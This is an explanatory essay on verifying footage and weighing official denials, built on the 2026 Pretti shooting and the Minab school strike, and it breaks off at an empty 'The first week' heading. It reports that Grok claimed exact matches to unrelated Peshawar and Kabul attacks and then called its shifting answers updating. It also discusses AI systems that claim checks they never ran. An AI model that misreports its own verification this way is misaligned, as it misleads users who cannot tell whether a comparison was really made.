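At 9:01 on the morning of January 24, the sun over Minneapolis is about 11 degrees above the horizon, so shadows are about five times as long as the objects that cast them. An hour later, the sun is at 18 degrees and shadows are about three times as long. On a clear day, an investigator can therefore use one measured shadow to detect that a video's stated time is an hour off. The sun is at 11 degrees again shortly before four in the afternoon, so the investigator also needs the shadow's direction to tell morning from afternoon. Shadows alone can't establish the date, because the sun follows almost the same path around November 18 and repeats both paths every year. Snow on the ground rules out many days, but weather rarely narrows the date to one.

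When several people have filmed the same event, investigators line up the recordings using a sound or movement that appears in all of them. One recording can then fill in what another missed, though not what every camera missed, and investigators no longer have to rely on phone clocks for the order of events. If they line up the recordings by sound, they need to make a small correction for distance. Sound travels about 320 meters a second in cold air, so a camera 100 meters away records a gunshot about 0.3 seconds late.

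Investigators also identify objects by comparison. They check the fins, bolts and markings on a piece of debris against reference photographs and rule out the weapons that don't match. This corrects the common error of naming a weapon from the size of the explosion. It identifies the type of weapon but not who fired it.

Investigators then check the footage against sources that don't depend on it, such as hospital records, witnesses or a satellite image of the crater. This protects against relying on a single record that someone staged or everyone misread, but it may not show who was responsible.

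Finally, investigators publish the frames, coordinates and reasoning. In Poynter's guide, Malachy Browne of the New York Times lists the questions to ask about any video, and the last is "how do you know?" Publishing the answer lets other people look for mistakes, though it doesn't make the finding correct.

### The shooting of Alex Pretti

On January 24, 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse who had been filming them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the agents, said the same day that Pretti had approached Border Patrol officers while carrying a 9 mm handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him (Minnesota Star Tribune, *Video shows agent disarming Pretti right before shots fired*). It said an agent fearing for his life then "fired defensive shots" (ABC News, *What we know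 about the latest Minneapolis shooting by federal agents*, 2026).

At least five bystanders recorded the encounter. Reuters confirmed the place and date from metadata in the original files (*The Beating and Repeated Shooting of Alex Pretti*, 2026), so there was no need to measure shadows. *A minute-by-minute timeline of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* (Vinick, Looft and colleagues, 2026) combined five verified videos for ABC News. The table gives its main points.

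| Time (a.m.) | What the videos appear to show |
|---|---|
| 8:58:11 | Pretti holds a phone up in front of a federal officer |
| 9:00:50 | An officer pepper-sprays Pretti |
| 9:00:56 | The officer pulls Pretti into the street |
| 9:01:02 | Three officers hold Pretti down while others surround him |
| 9:01:12 | One officer draws a handgun |
| 9:01:13 | Another officer takes a gun from Pretti's waist |
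| 9:01:14 | An officer in a gray jacket comes away holding a gun, and the first shot follows |
| 9:01:16 | Three more shots |
| By 9:01:19 | Six more shots |
| 9:02:28 | The officer in the gray jacket says "I got the gun" |

ABC's clock times are not exact to the second. ABC also reports how long before or after the first shot several events happened, and calculating the time of the shot from those intervals gives results from 9:01:13 to 9:01:16, depending on the event. The officer took the gun only about a second before the shot, so clock times like these could not establish which came first.

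The order of events rests on continuous footage, in which the officer comes away with the gun before the shot is heard. *Videos appear to show federal officer took gun away from Alex Pretti*, a CNN analysis by Bordeaux, Abou-Ghazala and Tolan, puts the gap at just over one second. The Wall Street Journal puts it at less than one. The two teams may have started counting at different moments, but both found that the officer had the gun before the shot.

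Bellingcat had reached the same conclusion on the day of the shooting. Raw Story's *Victim disarmed 'before first shot was fired' in latest agent-involved killing* quotes Bellingcat's posts, which describe a gun that "appears" to leave Pretti's possession before the first of at least ten shots. Most of the shots came after a brief delay, when he was already lying motionless.

The number of shots is one of the firmest findings. Lead Stories' *What We Know About Claim Alex Pretti, Was Disarmed* (2026) compared three videos, one of them filmed from the opposite side of the struggle, and reported one shot, then three, then one, then what sounded like five, for a total of ten. Drop Site News, which had obtained the video from the opposite side, also counted ten. Robert Maher, an audio forensics specialist, examined the recordings for ABC and found ten shots in less than five seconds. Some of these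 counts use the same recording, so their agreement is better evidence that the shots were counted correctly than that the recording is reliable.

Each claim in the DHS statement has to be checked separately against the footage. Pretti did have a gun, and Minneapolis police said he had a legal right to carry it. He did not point it at anyone in any of the videos. PolitiFact lists six analyses, by the New York Times, CNN, NPR, ABC, Reuters and Bellingcat, that show him holding a phone in his right hand. "Approached with a handgun" could be literally true of anyone who comes near an officer with a holstered gun, but most readers would picture the gun in his hand. Whether he "violently resisted" depends partly on how one describes a man moving underneath at least five officers, and video can't show whether an agent feared for his life.

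### What the videos left open

The biggest gap is what the first agent to fire knew. According to CNN's analysis, officers shouted "he's got a gun" as their colleague reached for Pretti's waist. An agent who heard the shout but didn't notice the gun being removed could have believed that Pretti was still armed. More than a minute after the shooting, the officer in the gray jacket was telling the others that he had the gun, which suggests that some of them may not have known. This bears on the agents' state of mind and perhaps their guilt, but it doesn't change the sequence of events.

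Another theory was that the confiscated gun had gone off by accident and prompted the shooting. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that employs the two men who fired, did not confirm this in its later notice to Congress. The footage also could not show who the masked agents were. ProPublica used government records to identify the two who fired, according to MPR News' *Federal agents identified in fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* (2026).

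CBP sent its notice three days after the shooting, and Associated Press' *2 federal officers fired shots during encounter that killed Alex Pretti* (2026) describes it. CBP's investigators had reviewed body-camera footage that the public had not seen. They reported that Pretti resisted as officers tried to take him into custody, that an agent repeatedly yelled "He's got a gun!" and that two officers fired, whereas the first DHS statement had mentioned one. MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* points out that their assessment did not mention Pretti attacking officers or threatening them with a weapon. This omission is strong evidence against the first account, because the agency had a strong reason to mention an attack and had more footage than anyone else.

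The county medical examiner classified the death as a homicide on February 2, which means that other people caused it, not that they committed a crime. Minnesota sued the federal government in March for access to evidence. Associated Press' *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors have since disclosed in court filings that they stopped sharing evidence with the state, which is still seeking the officers' phones and recordings of key interviews. The federal side has suggested that state prosecutors have no jurisdiction over federal officers. In October, Blume's *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (2026) described the criminal investigations as far from over.

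Nine months later, no footage had emerged of Pretti brandishing a weapon or attacking agents. That absence carries more weight because DHS, which said it had body-camera footage from at least four angles, would have had a strong motive to release any that supported the first account. Prosecutors often withhold evidence while a case is open, so the absence is not conclusive. But it counts for more with each month, so a system answering today should be more confident that no such attack happened than one answering on January 24.

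### Habits that carry over to an AI

The ABC timeline is a good example of how to separate observation from inference. The videos show an officer entering the struggle without a visible weapon and leaving it with a handgun. The handgun resembles the one that federal officials said Pretti was carrying, and the officer later says "I got the gun". No video directly identifies the gun, but ABC infers from these observations that it was probably Pretti's. A reader who doubts the conclusion can see which observation to challenge. An AI system can structure its answers the same way, whether the observations are its own or a newsroom's.

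Investigators also try to claim only what the material shows, which some coverage of the shooting did not do. The headline of Fingerhut (2026), *Trump White House says the latest Minnesota shooting victim had a gun*, continued, "None of the video footage shows that". Yet several of the videos show an officer taking a gun from the victim. The footage contradicts the claim that he brandished a gun, but the headline rejected the claim that he had one.

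EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch*, a newsletter on verification from Europe's public broadcasters, went too far in another way when it reported that synchronized footage had refuted claims of "domestic terror". Terrorism depends on intent, and footage can make terrorist intent very implausible without refuting it. John Cohen, a former DHS official who reviewed the videos for ABC, was more careful. He found "nothing in the video evidence that we've seen thus far" to support the idea that Pretti came to shoot agents. Because he limited his claim to the videos seen so far, it would have remained true even if a sixth had turned up the next day.

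When investigators publish details that others can check, they also expose their own mistakes. Readers can see that ABC's clock times conflict with its intervals only because ABC printed both. A vaguer article would have looked more accurate, but it would have been less useful. An AI system can make its claims checkable in the same way by giving the link, the timecode and the feature it relied on, so that the user can look at the same moment in the video.

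Public corrections matter because the first version of a story spreads furthest. DHS and CBP set a poor example, because CBP dropped the claim of an attack in a notice to Congress, and the public learned of it from reporters. A chatbot usually can't reach the people it misinformed the day before, but it can put a time on each answer and, if a user returns to the subject, begin with what has changed. Grok is better placed than most chatbots because it could add a correction directly under a post on X.

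### How well chatbots geolocate

Bellingcat has tested chatbots on geolocation several times. In 2023 it gave Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard chatbots a photo, the city and the date, and asked for precise coordinates. The testers removed the photo's metadata so the chatbots couldn't read the location from it. They supplied the city because investigators often know the general area already and need the exact spot. The results were poor. GIJN reports that Bard seemed more cautious and invented less than Bing, but both needed extensive prompting to produce anything halfway satisfactory.

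By April 2025, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, had seen AI improve dramatically at both geolocation and chronolocation. He compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one (quoted in Willison, 2025). AI does the same job faster, but investigators still have to check the result.

In June 2025, Bellingcat ran a larger test, giving 25 travel photos to each of 20 models and comparing their answers with those from Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. According to *Saturday OSINT Special!*, a summary for hobbyist investigators, the photos were unpublished and the whole prompt was "Where was this photo taken?" Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high) beat Google Lens, especially on city scenes. Gemini and Claude models often identified only the continent. The models struggled with rural scenes, although one photo was placed in the foothills of the Swiss Jura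 near Zurich, but only by o4-mini.

Accounts of the margin differ. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* calls o4-mini-high the clear winner in June, while Map Room Blog's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) says the few models that beat Google Lens did not beat it by much. Each model saw only 25 photos, so one or two lucky guesses could change a close ranking. The finding that most of the models did worse than Google Lens, a free tool investigators already had, is better supported.

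Two months later Bellingcat ran the trial again with 24 models, adding GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking, Grok 4 and Google's AI Mode. It left out five photos because it had published them in the June article. This was sensible, because a model with search might find a published photo next to its answer. In real use too, a chatbot that appears to geolocate a famous video may only have found an article that names the place. The user still gets the right answer, but the location hasn't been independently checked again.

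The 2023 and 2025 tests can't be combined into a single measure of progress, because they set different tasks. One was finding coordinates in a known city, which is close to what an investigator does. The other was naming a place from a photo alone, which is closer to GeoGuessr, where a model can do fairly well by recognizing the country. Neither test included an active war zone, with smoke, damaged buildings and people trying to mislead. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

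The neutral prompt in the 2025 test is worth copying for verification. If a user asks whether a clip shows the port and the chatbot says yes, it may be repeating what the question suggested, as the experiments with false premises suggest. The answer is stronger evidence if the chatbot names the port before anyone has mentioned it. Someone should still check the clip against a map, which takes minutes when the guess is right and would take days without a guess.

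### The other steps

Several steps are ordinary computing. An AI agent that can run code can download a file, compute its hash, calculate the sun's position or line up two soundtracks, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Errors come mostly from the inputs. The shadow formula is exact, but a shadow on a sloping street in a tilted photo is hard to measure, and gunshot-detection software may count an echo as a shot.

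Tracing a clip and finding older copies depend on what the investigator can access. Many platforms remove metadata when someone uploads a video, so a chatbot that sees only a repost can't do what Reuters did with the original files. Some chatbots can't open the post, as OpenAI pointed out when it complained about Full Fact's method. A chatbot in an ordinary conversation also usually can't ask the person who filmed a video for the file or phone a witness, as a journalist can, and it should not imply that it has.

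A model can help identify an object by suggesting what a fragment might be and finding reference photographs to compare it with. But it may give a convincing identification without making any comparison. ChatGPT made this kind of error when it reported a match between fires in Glasgow and Tel Aviv. Models can also collect reports in many languages within seconds, which helps with corroboration, but they don't reliably distinguish independent reports from copies.

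The general rule might be to trust an AI system most on steps whose output a person can check quickly, such as a proposed location or a timecode. If the system only labels a video "authentic", the user has nothing to check, and some AI-altered images of the Pretti shooting were meant to look authentic.

### Doing a check and reporting one

An AI system may check the material itself, for instance by comparing a video frame with a satellite image, or it may read that Reuters or Bellingcat has done so. Both are useful, but the system should say it checked the material only if it did, and otherwise attribute the check to the organization that did it.

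Suppose someone had asked an AI system about Pretti on the evening of January 24. If the system had only read the news, it could have answered that, according to Bellingcat's review of the footage, an agent appears to have taken Pretti's gun before the first shot, while DHS says Pretti approached officers with a handgun. The system should name who checked the claim, which part they checked, and when. It should not write "video confirms" as though it had watched the video.

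A system that had opened one of the clips could have said that an officer in a gray jacket comes away holding what looks like a handgun, and that a shot follows about a second later. It should have given the link and timecode and said that it had seen only one angle. It could not have concluded from that clip that the agents knew Pretti was disarmed, or that they had broken the law.

For a widely covered event, reporting other people's checks is usually safer for an AI system than doing its own, as Full Fact's tests before and after publication suggest. But the system will repeat any mistakes in those checks, and it may count six articles about the same five videos as six separate pieces of evidence. If nobody has examined a clip, the system has to check it itself or tell the user that it found no existing check.

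The worst case is a system that says it checked something when it only repeated a report or guessed. Users can't easily detect this, because "the buildings match" reads the same whether or not anyone compared the buildings. Developers could guard against it by letting a system describe a check as its own only when its log contains the corresponding action, such as opening the file or loading the map. This would stop the system from claiming a comparison that never took place, though it could still misread the map.

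When a system's own reading of a video conflicts with a published analysis, it should give more weight to the published one unless it has good reason not to, because the analysts have often seen more angles and better files. But newsrooms make mistakes too, so the system should also give the timecode where the two readings differ, so that the user can check that moment in the video.

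## How much is an official denial worth as evidence?

A denial's value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the speaker would be to deny an attack if responsible with how likely they would be to deny it if innocent. Governments, armies and police forces usually deny serious accusations whether or not they are true, so the two probabilities tend to be close, and a denial only slightly changes the odds that the speaker is responsible.

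Suppose a government denies 80% of the attacks it carried out and 95% of those it didn't carry out. It admits to 10% of its own attacks and, through error or pressure, to 0.5% of attacks by others. In the remaining cases, it gives another answer or none. These numbers are invented.

| Response | Chance if responsible | Chance if innocent | Likelihood ratio | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
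| Denial | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 46% |
| Admission | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 95% |
| Anything else | 10% | 4.5% | 2.2 | 69% |

An admission is much stronger evidence than a denial because innocent parties hardly ever admit to an attack. In the port city example, the probability that country A fired the missile had risen to 80% because of the clip. A denial from country A would lower that only to 77%.

The bottom row follows from the other two because the chances in each column must add up to 100%. If a denial counts in a government's favor, the other responses taken together must count against it.

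There is also a limit to how far a denial can lower the odds that a party is responsible. An innocent party can't deny more than 100% of the time, so the ratio is never lower than the chance that a responsible party would deny. To cut the odds to a tenth of their previous value, a denial must come from a body that denies at most one in ten of the attacks it carries out, and few armies have a record like that.

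Admissions can be incomplete. In March 2017 the US-led Coalition fighting the Islamic State (ISIS) bombed several places in Tabaqa, Syria. It later accepted that it had killed one civilian and injured another, while local people reported 10 to 20 deaths, according to an Airwars article in Responsible Statecraft, *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (2022). The admission is strong evidence for the one death but hardly any evidence against the other reported deaths. Some armed groups want credit for attacks, so a claim of responsibility from one of them is weaker evidence than an admission that harms the speaker's interests.

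### What makes a denial stronger or weaker

A speaker who doesn't know what happened will say the same thing whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. DHS later said that its first statement about Alex Pretti relied on reports from "a very chaotic scene", according to Scripps News' *Bystander videos highlight Trump administration's pattern of deception in Minneapolis*. An air force can check its flight logs to see whether it bombed a street, but a press office that replies after twenty minutes has probably not seen them.

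The value of a denial also depends on the speaker's record. In January 2026 The Washington Post's *Trump aides declared 16 DHS shootings since July justified before probes completed* reported that DHS officers had fired during arrests or at protesters 16 times in about six months. Each time, the administration had publicly called the officers' actions justified before investigations were complete. If it says this after every shooting, nobody can use the statement to tell a justified shooting from an unjustified one, though it might have been right every time. In four of ten cases, charges against the people fired at had collapsed after evidence emerged that contradicted the government's account.

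A bad record makes a denial worthless as evidence. The denial would be evidence of guilt only if the body denied accusations more often when guilty than when innocent, which must be rare. *Evidence contradicts Trump immigration officials' accounts of violent encounters* (Hickman, Hesson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a federal judge, Sara Ellis, on the government's claims about its operations in Chicago. "Every minor inconsistency adds up," she wrote, until it becomes difficult to believe almost anything the government says. The ratio has then risen to about 1, meaning the government is about as likely to deny an accusation when guilty as when innocent. Assuming the opposite of every statement goes too far, because even a habitual liar is sometimes falsely accused.

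A speaker who expects to be harmed by making a false denial has a reason not to make one. Gainor and Choi (2026) found in *DHS was quick to defend fatal ICE shootings in January* that DHS took much longer to comment after two more fatal shootings in July 2026 than it had in January, and that it softened some of its wording. By then, videos and court rulings had undermined its earlier statements, but DHS also had a new secretary who preferred a quieter style, so the change may not be due to embarrassment.

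Finally, some denials contain details that others can check, such as "We had no aircraft within 50 kilometers." A general claim like "we never target civilians" is not much use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an innocent force can give a detail that survives checking 60% of the time, and a responsible one 10% of the time. A surviving detail then has a likelihood ratio of 1/6 and lowers the probability that the force is responsible from 50% to 14%, a much larger drop than the bare denial produced. The detail is worth much less until someone has checked it.

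Gregory Bovino, then a Border Patrol commander, justified throwing tear gas at a crowd in Chicago by saying that a rock had hit him. Video contradicted this. Axios' *DHS statements unravel as evidence, courts contradict claims* (2025) reports that, during a three-day deposition, he first changed his claim to say that the rock had nearly hit him, then conceded that no rock had hit him until after he threw the first canister. His account would have been much harder to check against the video if he had said only that he felt threatened.

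A detail can also be wrong when the main claim is right. On Christmas Eve 2025, officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot the driver of a van in Maryland. DHS said his passenger had suffered whiplash in the crash. Local police found that the passenger was already in ICE custody at the time of the shooting, and DHS changed its account. But the driver later pleaded guilty to damaging two government vehicles by ramming them, according to The Washington Post's *17 drivers — including one in Chicago and another in Franklin Park*. The false detail was a good reason to trust DHS less, but it wasn't a good reason to conclude that the ramming never happened.

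### Counter-accusations, investigations and silence

Officials have other ways to respond to an accusation, and news reports tend to call several of them denials.

A flat denial commits the speaker to a definite claim. Israel's military denied that its troops were in the area when five-year-old Hind Rajab was killed in a car in Gaza City in January 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel army admits firing on car in Gaza death of five-year-old*. In August 2026 it acknowledged for the first time that it had fired on the car, Diamond, Salman and Liebermann (2026) report in *Israeli military admits for first time to firing on car*. A denial of presence is useful because evidence of presence is often easier to find than evidence of who fired. If satellite images show tanks on the street, the denial fails, and this counts against the army because it would have had less reason to deny being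 there if it had done nothing.

A counter-accusation combines a denial with a claim about someone else. If only two forces could have fired the missile, "they did it" adds nothing to "we didn't". A counter-accusation adds evidence when it comes with material others can examine, and AI systems should then give weight to that material, not to the accusation.

Officials in the same government can give different answers about the same event. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) reported in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* that, after the strike on the school in Minab, President Trump blamed Iran, his defense secretary said the United States was investigating, and US Central Command declined to comment. An AI system should say which official gave which answer and consider which of them was in a position to know.

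"We are investigating" is weak evidence that a force was involved in an attack, because a force that was nowhere near it can often say so quickly. It is weaker still from a body that opens an inquiry into every complaint. It is also a poor guide to what the public will eventually learn. The monitoring group Action on Armed Violence (AOAV) examined 52 publicly reported cases where Israel's military said it would investigate harm to Palestinian civilians. Osman's *Israel closes 8 in 9 war crime allegations without charges* reports that the military had closed 46 of them without holding anyone accountable or had left them unresolved. Both that headline and The Independent's, *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says*, imply that all 46 were finished, although some remained open.

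An investigation that ends without charges does not necessarily clear anyone of causing the deaths. *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) reports that Israel's military decided against a criminal investigation of its 2024 strikes on a World Central Kitchen aid convoy, which killed seven people, but said in the same statement that it had mistaken people in the vehicles for Hamas operatives. If asked who hit the convoy, an AI system should answer that Israel did and has said so. Investigators may also fail to identify suspects. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Israeli military investigations into deaths in Gaza*, citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reports 57 criminal investigations into deaths in Israeli military custody and no indictments. In most of the seven cases in which prisoners were shot, the army had been unable to identify suspects.

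How much a refusal to comment counts as evidence depends on how the agency usually responds. Some agencies never discuss operations, so they are about as likely to refuse when a claim is true as when it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. A refusal from an agency that normally rushes to deny accusations is stronger evidence that the accusation is true.

How much an official silence is worth as evidence depends partly on whether anyone asked. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal spent 18 months investigating Coalition airstrikes in Iraq. More than a month before publishing, they sent the Coalition the names of the dead and injured, satellite images and contact details for witnesses. Khan says in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that the Coalition answered their other questions but not those about the civilian deaths. That silence is some evidence that the Coalition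 had no good rebuttal, though it could also mean that nobody there had looked into the deaths. Silence is even weaker evidence when nobody knows to ask. The Washington Post reports that DHS went almost a year without acknowledging that one of its officers had killed a driver in South Padre Island, Texas, until a lawsuit brought out internal records.

### Grading the source and the statement separately

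Intelligence analysts mark some of these distinctions with the Admiralty code, which NATO uses. It gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. The labels here come from *Admiralty Scale*, a version of the code for software.

| Source | Reliability | Information | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
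| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

*The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by Pangea Research, explains that the letter reflects the source's history and the number reflects the particular report. A report marked B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits with other information, but nobody has independently confirmed it. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't tell, so they aren't the lowest ratings. Most first-time uploaders should be rated F, and most early claims 6. According to the US Army definitions quoted in Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, an F source "may or may not be reliable".

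The two grades can differ widely. A partisan source publishes whatever helps its side, which is sometimes the truth, as with the photograph of the Minab graves. The video of a Tomahawk missile hitting beside the school came from Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency that many analysts would grade D or E for reliability. Once Bellingcat had geolocated the video, the video's credibility grade could rise while Mehr's reliability grade stayed the same. Mehr's partisanship still matters because it affects what the agency leaves out. Mehr would hardly have released a video that showed an Iranian missile.

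A source with a good record can also be wrong, whether by mistake or by deceit. In August 2021 American officials said that a drone strike in Kabul had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. The New York Times found that the strike had killed ten members of one Afghan family. Someone who graded the Pentagon B (usually reliable) should still have graded the statement no higher than 3 (possibly true) until there was evidence from the scene.

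I would refine the code by grading a source separately on each subject, because a single letter would obscure the difference that matters most when judging a denial. Gaza's Health Ministry is part of the Hamas-led government, yet UN agencies and independent experts regard its casualty records as generally reliable, Frankel and Magdy note. Its first toll for the al-Ahli hospital explosion in October 2023 was 500. It revised this to 471 the next day, and US intelligence analysts estimated 100 to 300, according to Airwars. A ministry can keep good records over months and still publish a poor count on the first night. Likewise, an army may be accurate about where the front line is but unreliable about whom it has killed.

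### How often official accounts turn out to be wrong

Lists of failed official accounts are easy to find, but they don't show how often official accounts fail. GBH's *Minnesota shooting of Venezuelan man is the latest* (2026) describes five shootings in which video contradicted what immigration officials had first said. In one of them, federal authorities began investigating two officers for apparently untruthful statements under oath. Hickman and colleagues describe six incidents, including several of the same ones. The reporters chose only accounts that had failed, and a denial that turns out to be true rarely gets its own article.

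The Washington Post made a more useful list by trying to include every driver whom federal immigration officers had shot and injured or killed since January 2025, regardless of what evidence emerged later. The Post counts at least 17 shootings and describes 16. In six of those, video, a police finding or a collapsed prosecution has contradicted or undermined part of the official account. In three more, only the people shot, their companions or their lawyers have challenged it. The Post mentions no contradiction in the other seven. By this rough sorting, about 38% of the accounts have had a serious problem so far, compared with 100% in the lists of failures.

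The true share of false accounts could be higher than 38%, because some of the seven uncontradicted shootings were recent and some may have had no cameras nearby. It could also be lower, because the six include the Maryland case, in which the driver did ram the vehicles. Israel's military took more than two and a half years to reverse its account of Hind Rajab's death, so a denial that has stood for a month may be true or may just not have been disproved yet.

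Khan and Gopal's study of Iraq has the best design because they chose areas to survey instead of choosing disputed cases. They went house to house in three areas of northern Iraq, using satellite images from before and after the strikes so that they didn't miss destroyed buildings. They left out damage from demolitions, searched the rubble for bomb fragments, and checked each reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators. Of the 103 airstrikes they identified, one in five had killed civilians, 75 in all. The Coalition had acknowledged none of these deaths. Its own data implied that only one strike in 157 had killed civilians, according to Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (2018), an extract from their article.

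The Coalition acknowledged no civilian deaths from any of about 20 deadly strikes, which gives a rough likelihood ratio. With so few strikes, the true rate of acknowledgment could have been as high as 14%, so silence was at least 86% as likely after a deadly strike as after a harmless one. If the chance that a strike killed civilians was 20%, the Coalition's silence should therefore lower it to no less than about 18%. The Iraqi air force may have carried out some of these strikes, and the Coalition would have had no reason to acknowledge deaths from those. But the Coalition also hadn't acknowledged any of the 21 deaths within 50 meters of a strike in its own logs.

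The Coalition seems to have received allegations about few of these deaths before the survey, so the result reflects deaths it said nothing about more than deaths it denied. The survey also covered only three areas, which can't represent the whole war. Gopal thinks the Coalition had better informants there than in Anbar province. If so, the survey may understate the harm elsewhere.

The Coalition's internal assessments are closer to denials. After a lawsuit, the New York Times published more than 1,300 of them, and Airwars matched 70 to incidents about which the Coalition had asked it for more information. The Coalition had accepted that it harmed civilians in three of the 70 and called the other 67 "non-credible". In at least 18 cases it did so before Airwars replied, and there was no sign that it reopened any of them. Most assessments went no further than a list of yes-or-no questions,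 and a single "no" ended the assessment. In one case Airwars supplied the coordinates of a strike in Ma'moon, a neighborhood of Mosul, but the Coalition closed the file on the grounds that it had not struck a different neighborhood.

The Coalition had needed to ask about these cases, so they were probably vaguer than average, and three in 70 isn't its general rate of acceptance. Airwars was also assessing how the military had treated Airwars's own work, but The New York Times likewise found that the military had dismissed many allegations with little evaluation. "Non-credible" often meant that officials could not match a report to a strike, so an AI system should not paraphrase it as "the military found that no civilians died".

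Totals for the whole campaign show a similar gap. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reports that by March 2022 the Coalition had acknowledged 1,437 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated between 8,192 and 13,243. Part of the gap comes from different standards of proof rather than from false denials.

None of these figures can simply replace the invented ones in the first table, because the share of denials that prove false depends on how many accusations were true. With the chances in that table, if half of all accusations are true, 46% of denials are false. If only one in ten is true, 9% of denials are false, even though the body behaves the same way. To measure the ratio itself, researchers would have to list accusations before anyone knows which are true and follow all of them with equal effort, including those in which the accused body turns out to be innocent.

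### Evidence that officials can't publish

Officials often know things they can't reveal. An army knows where its own aircraft were, and it may have radar tracks or intercepted calls that it can't publish without exposing its methods. An army wrongly accused of a strike might therefore deny it without offering evidence. An AI system that sees only public material could give such a denial too little weight.

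The al-Ahli explosion shows that this objection is serious. Israel's military denied responsibility, blamed a failed Palestinian rocket, and cited its operational systems and other intelligence. It also released what it said was an intercepted call. The New York Times found that footage the military had highlighted did not show the rocket that hit the hospital. The case remains contested, but most of the investigations Airwars reviewed concluded that a Palestinian rocket was the likely cause. Anyone who took the military's mistake about the footage as proof of Israeli guilt went well beyond the evidence.

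But secret knowledge strengthens a denial only if the body would have answered differently had the secret evidence pointed the other way. If an army has perfect flight logs but denies every strike it is accused of, its denials give no information. If it admits half of the strikes it carried out, denies the rest, and denies 95% of those it didn't carry out, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.53 and lowers the probability that it carried out the strike from 50% to 34%. The objection therefore supports giving more weight to bodies that have admitted embarrassing things before, not to officials in general.

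Secret evidence can also be wrong. In 2015 the Coalition watched Basim Razzo's home in Mosul with drones and had weeks to plan its attack. It classified the house internally as an ISIS headquarters, then called it a car bomb factory when it posted a video of the bombing. The house was a family home, and four members of the family died. Khan and Gopal chose the case because the Coalition had taken more care over it than over most strikes. The declassified assessments also give reason for doubt, because many of the secret verdicts rested on an unfinished checklist.

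An AI system that can't see the evidence should grade "we have intelligence" as it would any other statement by a source. It can tell the user that the army denies the strike and says it has intercepts but has not released them. If an independent inspector or a court has seen the material and describes it, the system should give that account more weight, particularly if the inspector has contradicted the army before.

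The stronger the public evidence, the less room an AI system should leave for evidence it hasn't seen. If the only public evidence is a nine-second clip of smoke, a genuine intercept could easily reverse the answer. If debris, satellite images and several independently filmed videos agree, there would have to be a reason why all of them are misleading for an intercept to reverse it, and the bare claim that an intercept exists should change the estimate very little.

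## What should an AI have said about the Minab school strike as the evidence came in?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Within days, public evidence outweighed a president's denial, but more than eight months later the Pentagon still had not published its findings. The quoted answers below are examples of what an AI system could have said on each date, using only what was public by then.

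### The first day

Iran blamed the United States and Israel within hours. Nilo Tabrizy, a journalist who has covered Iran for The Washington Post and The New York Times, writes in New Lines Magazine that a video of the damaged school began to circulate. Tabrizy matched the building to a location in Minab and posted the coordinates on X the same day, according to *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. A widely shared post put the toll at 51 children killed and 60 students wounded.

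By that evening, an AI system could be confident that something had wrecked a school and about where the school was. The video was not enough to confirm the toll or identify the cause of the damage. Two countries were bombing Iran, so one of them had most likely hit the school, though a stray Iranian air-defense missile could also have done it. There was no public evidence about whether anyone had meant to hit the school.

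> A strike appears to have wrecked a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a journalist has matched video of the building to its location. The United States and Israel are both bombing Iran today, so one of them is the most likely attacker, but I've found nothing that shows which. The death tolls come from inside Iran, and nobody outside has checked them.

### What Grok said

Grok gave X users three different answers about one video of the school within 24 hours. It first said the video showed the aftermath of the Taliban's 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When a user asked for proof, it linked to an NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When challenged again, it said the crowds, the smoke and a silver car "all match exactly" and that there had been no strike on an Iranian school. It told other users the video came from a 2021 bombing of a girls' school in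 Kabul. Later it told some users that the video was from Minab and matched "100%".

DW, Germany's international broadcaster, checked the Peshawar claim and found that footage from 2014 looks entirely different. Grok had either never made the comparison it reported or got it badly wrong.

The Kabul answer may have come from posts on X. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites a report by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat that Grok's answers appeared to be shaped by misinformation on the platform, where some users were calling the footage propaganda. Grok also wrote that news of the attack came only from Iranian state media and that nobody could verify it independently. That was a fair reason to doubt the toll but a poor one to doubt the location, which anyone could check by comparing the footage with a satellite image, as Tabrizy did.

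When users accused Grok of lying, it answered that it was "just updating on verification". An AI system should change its answer when new evidence arrives, but Grok had claimed exact matches with two other attacks that a real comparison would have ruled out from the start. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok also gave contradictory answers about the photograph of the Minab graves.

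These reports list only errors, so they don't show how often Grok was right about Minab.

### The first week

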